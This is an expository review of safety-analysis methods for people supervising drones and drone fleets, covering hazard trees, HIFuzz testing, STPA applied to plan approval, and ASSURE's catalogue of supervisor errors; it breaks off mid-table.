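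Sorting incidents into categories can hide whether one problem caused another. *An Examination of UAS Incidents* describes a report that combined interference from an obstruction, a lost connection and an operator with impaired situation awareness. It classifies these under environmental problems, equipment issues and human factors, respectively. The categories are reasonable for counting, but they don't by themselves show whether the operator lost track of the drone because the connection failed or was already confused when it did. A better radio would help in the first case but might not in the second.

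### From a literature search to a tree

Vierhauser and colleagues started with hazards from the literature. They wanted trees that a team could reuse for a new small-drone system, so they did not tie the analysis to one aircraft. *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* also took its hazards from published analyses, in consultation with people who had studied and flown small drones. Its examples include temperatures and wind gusts outside the aircraft's specifications, both of which can occur without anyone making a mistake.

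The next step was to find the human interaction points in each hazard, where a person's action or inaction can affect it. In strong wind, for example, the supervisor decides whether to launch and may later have to notice that a drone is having trouble holding its position. Someone may also have to choose between landing at once and flying home against the wind. Each of these steps can go wrong separately, and a wind warning shown only before launch helps with just the first. A year earlier, members of the same group had approached the problem from the design side, when Agrawal and colleagues used structured probing questions to work out what a mission required of its people and drones.

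The team then assigned mission modes and hazard factors. A mission mode describes what is happening when the person acts, because the same action can be safe or disastrous depending on the situation. Cutting the motors is a good response to a failed takeoff, but at 40 metres it makes the drone fall. A hazard factor is a condition that contributes to the problem, such as glare on the screen or several drones taking off at once.

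A hazard tree starts with a general hazard at the top and branches into more specific ones, so a reader can trace a possible accident down to a person's action and the conditions around it. Vierhauser and colleagues also identified mitigations, measures that would prevent the problem or limit its effects. Tracing a branch down helps an engineer choose among them. If a supervisor sets a switch wrongly because its label is misleading, changing the label is likely to work better than telling everyone to be careful.

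### One branch, from hazard to mitigation

A flight in spring 2023 is the basis for one branch of a hazard tree. Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2024) describe in *HIFuzz* how one of their own autonomous drones crossed a geofence, left its route and climbed to 734 feet (224 m), well above the legal limit of 400 feet. The supervisor had not set an action for the drone to take at the fence. The throttle stick was just above neutral, and when the drone switched to stabilized mode, it climbed rapidly and flew north. The supervisor lost track of where it was going and did not act in time.

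In stabilized mode the software keeps the drone level, but the throttle stick controls the motors' thrust directly and nothing holds the height constant. A stick slightly above neutral can therefore keep the drone climbing. This stick position would have had no visible effect earlier in the flight, because the onboard software was flying the drone.

By default, PX4, the flight-control software on these drones, requires the throttle to be fully down before the motors can be armed. But if a person later takes control with the throttle down, the drone drops. The team had therefore told supervisors to move the stick to neutral during takeoff, when they might have several drones to watch.

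The table presents this error as a hazard tree. It is a worked example based on the 2023 flight and the team's later repairs, not a copy of a branch from 2021.

| Level of the branch | Entry |
|---|---|
| Top hazard | The drone leaves its permitted area or height |
| More specific hazard | The drone climbs when control passes to the supervisor |
| Human interaction point | The supervisor moves the throttle stick to neutral |
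| Mission mode | Takeoff, although the effect appears only at handover |
| Hazard factors | The stick must start fully down; the supervisor is watching several drones |
| Mitigations | Allow takeoff with the stick already in neutral; warn if it is anywhere else afterwards |

The events in this branch can occur even if the stick is working. The first mitigation removes a task from the supervisor, and the second detects when the stick has moved for some other reason. Chambers and colleagues made both changes after considering a simple reminder. They concluded that a reminder would not be enough because supervisors told them that the mistakes came from stress and workload during takeoff.

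This branch alone did not cause the incident, because the missing fence action and the late intervention also contributed. When the same person makes all the errors, multiplying their probabilities, as engineers do for independent causes in a fault tree, can give a badly wrong estimate of the chance of an accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that a supervisor forgets the fence action on one flight in ten, misplaces the stick on one in ten, and reacts too late on one in ten. Multiplying gives one flight in a thousand on which all three happen. If instead the errors occur only when the supervisor is rushed, which is on one flight in five, and each then independently has an even chance of happening, each error still occurs on one flight in ten overall. But all three now coincide on one flight in forty, 25 times the rate obtained by multiplying. A hazard factor such as workload therefore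 belongs in every branch that it affects.

### How the trees fared with incidents and experts

Vierhauser and colleagues checked how many recent drone incidents reported by the media and regulatory bodies their trees covered. They concluded that the hazards from the literature search gave "effective coverage" of a wide variety of drone uses. Their abstract gives no percentage, which would in any case depend on how specific the branches were. A tree with a single branch labelled "the operator makes a mistake" would cover many accidents without helping anyone prevent them. A match is more impressive when the branch identifies the action, the mission mode and a mitigation that would have made a difference.

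For the second evaluation, six domain experts used the trees to identify and document hazards in small-drone scenarios. The researchers found that the trees stimulated thinking about safety and helped the experts identify, and potentially mitigate, hazards in human-machine interaction. This is a fair test of whether people can work with the trees, but weaker evidence about how many hazards they would miss. To measure that, experts would need to analyse comparable scenarios with and without the trees, and their results would need to be scored against an independent list of hazards.

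Six people are also too few to support a precise claim about experts in general. Even if all six had found the trees useful, the result would be statistically compatible with nearly 40% of experts not finding them useful. That calculation assumes the six were a random sample, which is rarely true of experts who agree to join a study.

Coverage of reported incidents has a different weakness, because most mistakes are never reported. In *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Murphy, Manzini and Peres documented 51 human errors in 34 drone missions after Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022. None directly caused an aircraft to fail, though four led to other kinds of failure, so a journalist would have had no crash to report. The same errors might cause a crash on another day, yet a set of trees could match every accident in the newspapers without including them.

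Regulators' files have gaps too. Introducing a set of 50 drone reports from its confidential aviation incident reporting system, NASA warns that such data has statistical limits and recommends reading the reports for what people say happened and why. One is from a government pilot who flew a demonstration outside the area covered by the organisation's permission. Reports like this can suggest new branches for a hazard tree, which may be a better use of them than scoring existing branches.

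The most basic limit of a hazard tree is that it can contain only hazards somebody has thought of. Knowing about a hazard also doesn't ensure that a design avoids it. Confusion about height had already brought down the Kansas drone when, in August 2023, the Notre Dame group's own drone came alarmingly close to the ground on its way home and the supervisor had to take control. According to an incident note that Chambers and colleagues reproduce, missions specified altitude in metres above sea level, and the flight controller had a wrong altitude reading.

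### HIFuzz: giving the drone the wrong inputs

HIFuzz looks for hazards that are missing from the list. It adapts fuzz testing, which feeds software large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Here the inputs are actions a person might take, such as moving the throttle during takeoff, choosing a different flight mode or cutting the motors. Chambers and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2021 study, assume from the start that the system is flawed.

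Each test specifies the person's role, the device they use, the drone, the action and the conditions in which it happens. One example takes place in a 20-knot north wind. The supervisor pushes the throttle up during takeoff, then switches the drone to stabilized mode in flight. A mission commander then presses the button that orders the drone home. If the drone never reaches the state that an action requires, the test is invalid and counts as neither a pass nor a failure.

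The researchers tested DroneResponse, the research system for emergency missions. They read 272 issues from its software repository, from July 2021 to August 2023, and selected two field incidents. One was the climb to 734 feet. In the other, a supervisor switched to stabilized mode with the throttle down, and the drone oscillated and landed hard. Varying the modes, throttle positions, wind, fence settings and human actions around these incidents gave about 160,000 possible tests, not counting variations in exact timing.

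HIFuzz tests at three levels. At the first, software simulates both the person and the drone, so the team can run many tests without danger. At the second, real people use a real handheld controller with simulated drones. The third is a real flight. Between levels, the team chooses which tests to take further, and no test reaches the field until a safety assessment has addressed its known hazards.

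### Simulated people: 700 tests

The team ran 700 tests at the first level, covering fewer than one in 200 of the possible combinations. The software flagged a flight as abnormal if it went too high, took too long, landed too fast or did not finish with the motors disarmed. It also measured how far each flight strayed from an ideal route. These checks can detect an unexpected route, but the researchers still had to imagine how a real supervisor would have perceived and responded to it.

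They then sorted the tests into nine groups with similar inputs and outcomes. Where a group contained abnormal flights, they took the most typical one and added unusual cases from the edges of the groups. In about an hour they had chosen 29 tests to repeat with people.

### Real people and simulated drones: 29 tests

Two of the researchers ran these tests, one operating the simulation and the other acting as supervisor. The supervisor received instructions through a phone app on what to do and when. Four researchers then reviewed the results and classed 19 tests as problematic and 10 as acceptable. Because the team deliberately picked abnormal flights, this proportion does not estimate how often things go wrong in normal use.

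Deciding which tests showed a problem took some discussion, because the four reviewers initially agreed on only 17 of the 29. Three tests involved the switch that cuts the motors, and each ended differently. One drone landed immediately, as it should have. Another flew back to its launch point. In the third test, commands from the person and the onboard software conflicted until the drone crashed. The group classed the return flight as a problem, even though it caused no damage, because the supervisor had asked for something else.

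The reviewers identified eight types of problem, and some tests had more than one.

| Problem | Tests |
|---|---:|
| The onboard software ignored the supervisor's input | 7 |
| The supervisor lost track of a complicated series of events | 6 |
| The control sticks were in the wrong position | 5 |
| The supervisor changed mode at the wrong moment | 4 |
| The supervisor did not fly in the way the current mode required | 4 |
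| The supervisor had not set up the fallbacks properly | 3 |
| The drone changed mode without notifying the supervisor | 3 |
| A switch offered a mode that the supervisor should not use | 1 |

In the most common problem, which was hardly the supervisor's fault, the onboard software did not recognise that a person was intervening and kept sending its own commands. Chambers and colleagues compare this to the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which software repeatedly pushed the nose of a Boeing 737 MAX down while the pilots tried to raise it. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because the airliners' software was reacting to false sensor readings, while the drone's software could conflict with the supervisor's commands without any false reading.

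The switch problem appeared only once, but it could have kept the supervisor from flying the drone manually. One position of a switch on the handheld controller put the drone into offboard mode, in which it follows its onboard computer and no longer responds to the controller. A supervisor trying to take manual control could choose that position by mistake.

The researchers had not anticipated either vulnerability, even though some of them had helped build the 2021 trees. This is good evidence that a careful search of the literature leaves gaps. A general branch about ignored commands might still have covered the first problem, but the test showed the particular combination of command, mode and software that produced it.

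In another test, the supervisor, following the app, took the apparently harmless step of switching to stabilized mode while the drone was climbing under its own control. The drone kept climbing to 377 metres, more than three times the legal limit, and travelled over 550 metres before the other researcher ordered it to land. The team suggested moving the stabilized setting to a less prominent position on the controller and adding a monitor to detect such uncontrolled flight.

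Because the app prompted every action, these tests reveal little about whether supervisors notice problems. They show how the drone responds after a person acts, and the two people involved already knew the system well. Chambers and colleagues plan to let people interact more freely and to include the other roles. They also acknowledge that limitations in the software connecting the handheld controller to the simulator made this level less realistic than they had intended.

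### Real flight: one test

By publication, the team had run one field test. It confirmed that a fix, apparently the new takeoff routine with the throttle in neutral, solved a problem found at the two earlier levels. Other fixes were still to be field-tested.

Field experience had already been essential to understanding the throttle problem. Supervisors nearly always remembered to move the stick during takeoff, but they often left it slightly off neutral, with serious consequences. A program simulating the supervisor can reproduce that stick position, but only a human supervisor can report having been anxious about the other drones.

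Real flights also expose faults that a simulator misses. For several months, DroneResponse had a bug that disrupted about one takeoff in seven in the field but never appeared in simulation. If the bug occurred at random, a single test flight would miss it six times out of seven, and testers would need 20 flights for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. One successful flight is therefore encouraging evidence that the throttle repair works, but very little evidence that the new routine has no rarer faults.

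### Follow-up work to 2026

Some later work turns test results back into trees. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), from the same laboratory, introduces SaFUZZ, a tool that tests mode changes, fallbacks and handovers of control. In a drone like those in DroneResponse, the mission software and the flight controller each have their own set of states. Each can behave correctly by itself while the combination is unsafe, for instance when the mission software is still in its search state but the flight controller has begun a fallback. SaFUZZ looks for such combinations, and it found previously undocumented vulnerabilities in the fallback logic and in how the two layers interact.

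SaFUZZ uses known hazards to generate its tests and then automatically produces fault trees from the results. This partly answers the objection that a fault tree includes only what people have already thought of, but people still choose where the search begins and what counts as a failure. In a related student project at Notre Dame, Mimnaugh and Porter turned HIFuzz results into draft safety cases for people to review.

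A different line of work tries to make the supervisor's mistakes less dangerous. The software in *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* treats a spoken or on-screen command as a request. In the example settings, a request can move the drone at most one metre sideways or half a metre up or down. Before the drone moves, the software checks the terrain, the distance to other drones, the drone's speed limits, the confidence level of its interpretation of the command, and whether its information about nearby drones is too old. It shortens an unsafe path until it is safe, or rejects the request if no safe version exists. The paper describes its laboratory tests of voice and on-screen commands as initial validation.

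Such small steps suit a drone hovering near people, for example one that needs to shift slightly before lowering a package. They would not help a supervisor steer a fast drone around a crane. A refused command could also look to the supervisor like the most common problem in the HIFuzz tests, an ignored command, because both leave the drone where it was. The supervisor needs to know immediately which has happened. After a refusal, asking for a different direction may be enough, but if the software is ignoring all input, the supervisor may have only seconds to find another way to take control.

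## System-theoretic analysis of an operator who approves a fleet's plans

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst starts with the commands that people and software give and works out when each one would be dangerous, whereas a hazard tree starts with hazards that are already known. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the method, and she and John Thomas published the *STPA Handbook* in 2018. Leveson also worked on the 2021 study by Johnson and colleagues, who applied STPA to a system in which software proposes plans for several drones and a person approves or denies them.

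### Safety as a control problem

Older methods mostly treat an accident as a chain of failures, so the remedy is to make the parts more reliable or put barriers between them. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that this misses accidents in which every part works as designed. She instead treats safety as a control problem. Someone or something has to keep the system within safe limits, such as a minimum distance between two drones, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate.

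The basic unit of the analysis is a control loop, in which a controller (a person or a computer) gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses commands using a process model, its picture of the current state of the process. Leveson calls this a mental model when the controller is a person. If the feedback is wrong, late or missing, the model no longer matches the process, and a command that seems sensible can be dangerous.

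Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in which none of the safety devices failed. During a restart, an automatic protection system closed a reactor's gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as designed. This trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. The operators had added heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly, and they had no display of how fast the temperature was rising.

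### Losses and hazards

The first step of STPA is to list the losses that stakeholders will not accept. Johnson and colleagues chose a failed mission, a death or permanently disabling injury, and lost or damaged equipment. They then listed hazards and linked each one to the losses it could cause. The hazards included drones not completing their mission and drones flying too close together or too far apart. Not completing a mission counts as a hazard because in a search, for example, it could lead to the missing person's death.

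A third hazard is structural damage to a drone, which the study links only to lost or damaged equipment. That looks like an omission, since a drone that breaks up over a crowd could injure someone. But a reviewer can find it quickly because the analysts had to write down the link between the hazard and its losses.

Analysts can then reword each hazard as a constraint, a rule that the system must enforce. McCafferty and Bumgardner did this in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator* for a remotely piloted, 1:8.5-scale model of an Airbus A320. They reworded the hazard of flying too close to something as a requirement that the aircraft keep a minimum distance from people, other aircraft, airspace boundaries and objects.

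### The control structure

The second step is to draw the controllers in order of authority, with commands going down and feedback going up. The diagram by Johnson and colleagues has three levels of control above the drone's own equipment.

| Controller | Main responsibilities | Commands it gives | What it has a model of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | State the aims of the mission; ensure that the system follows them | Mission aims; approve or deny a plan | Fleet software; drones; environment and mission |
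| Fleet software | Propose plans; coordinate the drones; deliver approved plans | Tasks for each drone | Drones; environment and mission |
| Flight controller on each drone | Control the drone's position and path; carry out its tasks | Commands to motors and mission equipment | Its own drone; environment and mission |

The operator, who is a supervisor in the sense used so far, receives proposed plans and reports on the fleet's condition.

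The diagram gives the fleet software no model of the operator, although the operator has a model of the software. The software monitors what the operator enters but does not estimate how busy the operator is or how much of a plan they have read. Johnson and colleagues do not discuss this gap, but it helps explain two of the ways an approval can come too late.

### When an approval is unsafe

In the third step, the analyst takes each command and looks for situations in which it would create a hazard. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

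- The controller does not give it when it is needed.
- The controller gives it when it is dangerous.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller applies it for too long or stops too soon.

The study's examples for "approve" are failing to approve a plan that would meet the objectives, approving one that would not, and approving one too late for it to meet them. The fourth way does not apply because approval is a single action with no duration.

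The study classifies some early approvals as late. If a supervisor approves a plan an hour ahead and conditions then change, the approval came too early, but the plan is out of date by the time the drone carries it out. The category matters little as long as the analysis records the case. McCafferty and Bumgardner took the same view when they classified lowering the landing gear too late as not lowering it, because the result was the same.

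### Three ways to approve too late

The fourth step is to find loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command could come about or how a command could fail to take effect. Johnson and colleagues describe three scenarios for late approval. To illustrate them, suppose several drones are searching a river for a missing person, and the software proposes sending one to an island.

In one scenario, a plan becomes urgent without the operator knowing. When the proposal to search the island arrives, the drone can leave at any time in the next half hour. Then the wind strengthens, flying takes more battery power, and the drone has to leave within five minutes to finish the search and get home. The system's designers didn't provide an alert for a change in urgency, so the operator sees the same proposal as before and deals with something else first. When they approve it ten minutes later, the drone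 can no longer finish the search and get home.

In another case, the software replaces plans faster than the operator can assess them. If a plan takes 30 seconds to read and a new version arrives every 20 seconds, the operator never finishes reading one before it is replaced. They can keep reading and approve nothing, or approve a plan they have not checked. Being more alert will not help, because the software controls how often the plans change.

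A plan can also go stale between approval and execution. The study gives five possible reasons:

- The system lets the operator approve plans far in advance.
- Interference or a degraded system delays the command to the drone.
- The operator cannot change a plan after approving it.
- The software generated a plan that the drones cannot carry out.
- The system has no way to detect that a change has invalidated an approved plan.

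The morning rooftop scan in Tolleson became stale in much the same way when the crane went up.

A delayed radio command fits poorly under the heading "approved too late" because the supervisor may have approved the plan on time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the handbook's distinction between scenarios in which a controller gives an unsafe command and those in which a command is not properly received or carried out. This distinction helps in choosing a remedy, since training might stop a supervisor from approving plans too far ahead but cannot reduce a delay in the radio link.

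### From a scenario to a recommendation

Johnson and colleagues identified 130 scenarios, which led to 65 design recommendations and 64 open questions. Their short paper presents only examples of these. Johnson's master's thesis at MIT, *STPA Hazard Analysis of Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerials Systems* (2021), gives a fuller account.

The scenario in which a plan becomes urgent leads to a recommendation that the system alert the operator when a task becomes time-sensitive. It leaves open how to give the alert and how urgent tasks should be displayed differently from others. An engineer can trace the recommendation back through the scenario to the late approval, then to the hazards and losses. If someone later proposes removing the alert to reduce clutter, the team can see which accident it was meant to prevent.

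To give this alert, the software would have to calculate a deadline for every waiting plan. It would also have to sound the alert early enough for the supervisor to read the plan and for the command to reach the drone. In the river example, an alert at the five-minute mark would come too late.

When plans change too quickly, the study recommends that constant updates never prevent the operator from giving input. Freezing a plan for a minute while the supervisor reads it would achieve this, but the frozen plan can become outdated. Because a fix for one scenario can cause another, Johnson and colleagues require analysts to repeat STPA after each design change. They also ask who rechecks an approved plan and when an operator may approve one in advance.

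The study analysed an abstract model, not a working fleet. It makes a good case that these scenarios are possible in any system with this structure, but it contains no evidence of how often they occur or whether the recommendations would prevent them. The authors justify starting with this kind of analysis by arguing that simulations reveal only what they are designed to test and often assume that the automation is reliable.

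### An illustration: "pause the fleet"

The same method works for other commands. The following analysis of "pause the fleet" is an illustration and was not part of the 2021 study. It assumes that the command makes all the drones stop and hover until the supervisor releases them or a fallback takes over. Unlike an approval, a pause has a duration, so it can be unsafe in all four ways.

| How the pause is unsafe | Situation | Possible result |
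|---|---|---|
| Not given | One drone vanishes and another is about to fly the same route | The second drone hits the same obstacle |
| Given when dangerous | A rescue helicopter is descending towards the fleet | The drones hover in its path instead of leaving |
| Too early | The drones have taken off but not yet reached separate heights | They hover too close together |
| Too late | Two drones are already closing on each other | They collide before they can stop |
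| Wrong order | The supervisor pauses the fleet before moving one drone away from a road | The paused drone ignores the order to move |
| Too long | The supervisor is still investigating while the batteries run down | Several drones return to base at once |
| Too short | The supervisor releases the fleet before the helicopter has left | The drones fly back into its path |

The danger of pausing drones for too long is easy to overlook because hovering seems safe. Suppose five drones each have 12 minutes of battery left and need 8 minutes to get home. The supervisor can pause them for only 4 minutes before all five have to leave, and they may then converge on the same landing area. The display could show how much pause time remains, and the software could send the drones home one at a time.

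The supervisor may also give the right command at the right time and still not stop every drone. Suppose the screen changes to "paused" when the ground station sends the command, but one of the five drones has lost its link. Four drones hover and the fifth flies on, while the supervisor believes the whole fleet has stopped. A sensible fix is to mark a drone as paused only when its own status reports show that it is stationary. This leaves open what the other four should do if the fifth never confirms.

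McCafferty and Bumgardner analysed a similar command, an emergency parachute action on their model airliner. They found that the crew might fail to give the command because the pilot was still trying to regain control, because the colleague responsible for sending it was not ready, or because a faulty light made them think the parachute was not armed. The crew might also give the command when they could still recover the aircraft, for instance if the display showed the wrong altitude.

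Another of McCafferty and Bumgardner's findings closely resembles the throttle problem in DroneResponse. Someone in the control station could bump the throttle while the autopilot was flying, and the aircraft would respond to the new position once the pilot took over. Neither the throttle nor the flight displays had a position indicator. The Notre Dame team discovered its throttle problem in flight, whereas McCafferty and Bumgardner appear to have found theirs by analysis.

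### How a supervisor comes to believe the wrong thing

STPA uses the same control loop to describe people and computers. Thomas (2018) labels the process model "beliefs" in both cases. Software engineers and human-factors specialists can therefore use the same diagram, but it does not explain how a person forms a belief or fails to revise it. Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, argued that analysts needed more guidance on how people contribute to accidents.

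France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, proposed an extension to explain why an unsafe action can seem appropriate to the person taking it. They demonstrated it on the Air France Flight 447 accident, analysing how pilots control pitch when recovering from a stall.

*Engineering for Humans*, an earlier presentation on automated parking from the 2016 MIT STAMP Workshop, describes the procedure. After identifying the unsafe commands, the analyst lists what the person needs to know about the state of the process, how it behaves, and the environment. The analyst then looks for ways the person's beliefs about these could be wrong, reasons the person might not correct them, and unsafe decisions the person might make.

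In the river example, a supervisor might believe that the drone has plenty of battery, that the software would warn them if a plan became urgent, and that the wind has not changed. Given these beliefs, it is reasonable to leave the proposal until later. But the battery reading may have dropped while they were watching another drone. Training could correct the mistaken belief that the software gives warnings, and an alert could draw attention to the battery. Neither would be enough for a supervisor who knew the deadline but judged another task more important.

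France's 2017 thesis, *Engineering for humans*, also used the extension to compare how different designs would affect an operator's behaviour. Thomas gives a car example that shows why such comparisons are useful. The US road safety agency criticised a type of gear lever for giving drivers poor feedback and making it easier to select the wrong gear. Audi used a similar lever in its A8, but the car's software applies the parking brake if the driver gets out. A driver could still select the wrong gear in the A8, but the mistake is less likely to lead to an accident.

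*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) also applies an extension of STPA to people supervising real drones, in this case on a Norwegian military training course. Operators managed up to three drones and switched between directing the mission and handling launches, landings and batteries. They sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, and alerts sometimes overwhelmed them. The drones' fallbacks worked reliably, but operators were unsure which sensors the drones would prioritise and whether the drones would continue a task.

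These observations make it more plausible that mistaken beliefs about automation are a practical problem. They are weaker support for the researchers' claim that their method was complete in a way that ad hoc analysis could not be, because the researchers did not run an ad hoc analysis for comparison.

### Working without probabilities

STPA does not estimate how likely an accident is. Leveson defines risk by how well a system's controls enforce its safety constraints, not by the probability and severity of failures. McCafferty and Bumgardner add that numerical estimates can give a false sense of accuracy. Setting probabilities aside made their team take every unsafe command seriously. When an action seemed like something an operator would never do, they could consider that "the operator might do that under certain circumstances" and look for those circumstances.

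Leaving out probabilities makes sense while searching for hazards, especially when the estimates would be guesses. But the lack of numbers becomes a problem when a company can afford only one of two improvements. STPA can show that an urgency alert and a better radio could each prevent accidents, but not which would prevent more. It also can't establish how often a supervisor will intervene in time, which a safety case must do if it relies on intervention.

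### Expertise and volume

The results also depend on who does the analysis. According to *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), identifying unsafe commands relies heavily on the analyst's expertise and understanding of the system. McCafferty and Bumgardner needed an estimated 10 to 15 hours of reading and tutorials before they were comfortable with the method. They initially mistook a network switch for a controller. Their team also disagreed about whether a command to roll the aircraft moved its flaps, until the engineer who wrote the code found that someone had disabled that instruction.

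They consider such discoveries a benefit, because drawing the control structure made people compare their assumptions about the aircraft. That is a fair reply, but the benefit depends on including people who know the design. If the whole team had shared a wrong assumption, there would have been no disagreement to reveal it.

STPA can also produce more results than a team can use. McCafferty and Bumgardner found 73 unsafe commands from 33 control actions. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) reports that the method can produce up to a few thousand requirements for something as complex as helicopter operations, with no established framework for prioritising them. Users can start with a simple control structure and add detail where it matters. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), which covers electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, adds ranking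 to the third and fourth steps. Ranking makes the output more manageable, but someone must judge which scenarios matter most. This may bring back some of the subjectivity that STPA avoids by leaving out probabilities.

McCafferty and Bumgardner considered only scenarios in which a controller gives an unsafe command, and left out those in which a safe command is lost or badly executed. This is understandable given their limited time and fixed design, but it is a large omission for an aircraft that depends on a radio link.

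### Comparisons with older methods

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) randomly assigned 21 students to three groups of seven to compare STPA with fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis. The students analysed software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. With STPA, these inexperienced analysts identified more distinct software safety requirements but took longer. They found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand. The number of requirements does not measure how well they would prevent serious accidents, and students may not perform like professional engineers.

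By contrast, Sulaman and colleagues found similar results when they applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis to the same forward collision avoidance system. The advantage of STPA may therefore depend on the system and could be greater where people and several computers share control.

Leveson relies most on a 2022 comparison of STPA with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) at a fertiliser plant. In a HAZOP, experts look for dangerous deviations such as a pipe with no flow. The HAZOP team had recommended 436 actions before the plant opened, but it missed a valve requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire identified the problem from information available before the plant opened, with less than half as many people and less than half the time.

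This is stronger evidence than a count of requirements, because the predictions could be checked against a real accident. But it covers only one plant and one accident, and Leveson, who developed STPA, acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist. The time savings also may not carry over to drones. McCafferty and Bumgardner found that STPA took significantly longer than their usual flight-test hazard analysis, although they were new to the method and their usual analysis may be simpler than a HAZOP.

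They also found STPA weak at identifying specific hardware failures. It led their team to discuss whether the aircraft might run short of power, but it could not determine whether they had chosen the right batteries. In the river search, STPA can likewise reveal that a late approval might leave a drone without enough charge to get home, but an engineer would need battery tests and wind data to calculate the latest safe approval time.

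## Counting the supervisor's possible errors: the FAA-funded study of delivery and fire drones

ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) starts from the supervisor's tasks, rather than from commands as STPA does, and identifies how a person could get each part of each task wrong. ASSURE is an alliance of universities that does drone research for the FAA. The document is the final report of its project A26, whose team came from Oregon State, Drexel and Kansas State.

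US rules generally prohibit one person from operating several drones at once, and the project was meant to help the FAA decide how it might relax them. The team reviewed about 100 papers and found little useful evidence. Most papers described simulator experiments with groups of two to twenty vehicles. Very few measured collisions or lost aircraft, and none involved real drones on missions like those companies were planning.

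ASSURE's project page, *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements for Multi-UAS Components*, describes plans for a small study of people supervising deliveries on a campus. In September 2021 the team dropped its work with human participants in favour of more computer modelling, partly because no suitable systems were available. The results therefore describe the errors a supervisor could make and how busy one might be, rather than observed behaviour.

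### A control room and a ridge

In the delivery scenario, one person in a climate-controlled room supervises up to 100 identical drones. ASSURE calls this work loosely coupled, because each drone has its own delivery and doesn't need to coordinate with the others. The analysis covers the cruise to the customer and back, but not takeoff, landing or the delivery itself. Industry experts told the team that the supervisor would have some training but perhaps only a high-school education.

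In the fire scenario, the supervisor works outdoors with up to 11 drones of two kinds. Some drop small spheres that ignite and start a controlled fire along a ridge, while others watch the area with cameras. The work is tightly coupled because the drones have to cooperate. The supervisor also has to coordinate with a communications lead and a logistics coordinator. When the report was written, people on the ground monitored these burns, so the scenario is partly a forecast.

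The delivery supervisor has 11 tasks. Four are routine: accepting drones, monitoring them, handing them over and contacting other people. The other seven, such as landing a drone or taking manual control, arise only when something unexpected happens, so the supervisor would spend almost all of a quiet shift monitoring.

### Four steps, and failure by action or inaction

ASSURE divides each delivery task into as many as four mental steps: acquiring information, assessing it, deciding what to do, and executing the decision. To land a drone, for example, the supervisor has to see the controls, work out which one is right, confirm that the drone needs to land, and give the command. Talking to a colleague has different steps. The speaker forms an intention, puts it into words and says it, and the listener hears the words, takes them in and understands what the speaker meant.

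A step can fail because the supervisor does the wrong thing or does nothing. The table applies this distinction to the task of acknowledging an alert about an unexpected event. This task has no execution step because carrying out the emergency procedure counts as a new task.

| Step | Failure by action | Failure by inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | None | Does not attend to the alert |
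| Assess | Misinterprets the alert | Does not understand the alert |
| Decide | Starts an emergency procedure that is not needed | Does not start one that is needed |

Inaction can also be correct. If the alert is false, the supervisor should decide not to start the emergency procedure. That decision would look the same as a failure to notice the alert in a log of the supervisor's commands.

ASSURE added 12 errors that can affect the order or timing of any task. For example, a supervisor can start too late, repeat a step, insert a step from another procedure, or give the right command to the wrong drone. That last error is easier to imagine when a map shows 100 similar symbols.

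The team then sorted the errors using a scheme that accident investigators apply to aviation. A decision error is a mistake in thinking, a skill-based error is a mistake in doing, and a perceptual error is a mistake in sensing. A violation is a deliberate departure from the rules, either habitual or exceptional. The team added knowledge errors to the scheme, in which the person lacks the necessary information. ASSURE calls all of these errors "hazards", but in the sense used so far they are errors that may or may not put a drone in a hazardous state.

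### From a low battery to a remedy

ASSURE's summary gives 38 unexpected events for the delivery scenario, while its detailed catalogue and its list of findings give 34. The events range from a cancelled order to a mid-air collision. The team rated the severity of each from 1 to 10, with a cancelled order at 1 and a failure of the supervisor's workstation at 10. If the workstation fails, a central system should transfer the drones to someone else.

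One trigger for this transfer is several minutes without input from the workstation. This is meant to detect a broken mouse or keyboard, but a supervisor with nothing to do also provides no input. The system could take drones away from a supervisor who was watching them carefully, unless supervisors learned to click occasionally to prevent it.

Another event is a battery that drains unexpectedly, so that the drone cannot reach the customer or get home. Suppose the supervisor sees the alert but assumes that the drone will turn back by itself, as drones have done after earlier alerts. The supervisor does nothing, and the drone comes down in a street. The story is invented, but ASSURE's categories lead from the error to possible remedies:

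- **Error:** The supervisor attended to the alert but misinterpreted it, which is a decision error in the assessment step.
- **Cause:** The supervisor had become complacent. ASSURE classes complacency as an adverse mental state, along with mental fatigue and a narrow focus of attention.
- **Mitigation:** ASSURE matches adverse mental states with seven of its nine classes of mitigation, leaving out organisational support and personnel selection.

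If the supervisor had misread the situation because faulty software displayed an old battery level, the error would be the same, but the remedy would be to repair the software. ASSURE found 78 possible causes of decision errors, 18 of which involve interactions with automation. Four of those 18 are hardware or software failures. The other 14 concern the supervisor's trust in or understanding of the automation, and for these ASSURE suggests training or a decision aid whose reasoning is easier to see.

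The table lists all nine classes of mitigation, with illustrations of how each might help with a low battery.

| Class of mitigation | Possible measure |
|---|---|
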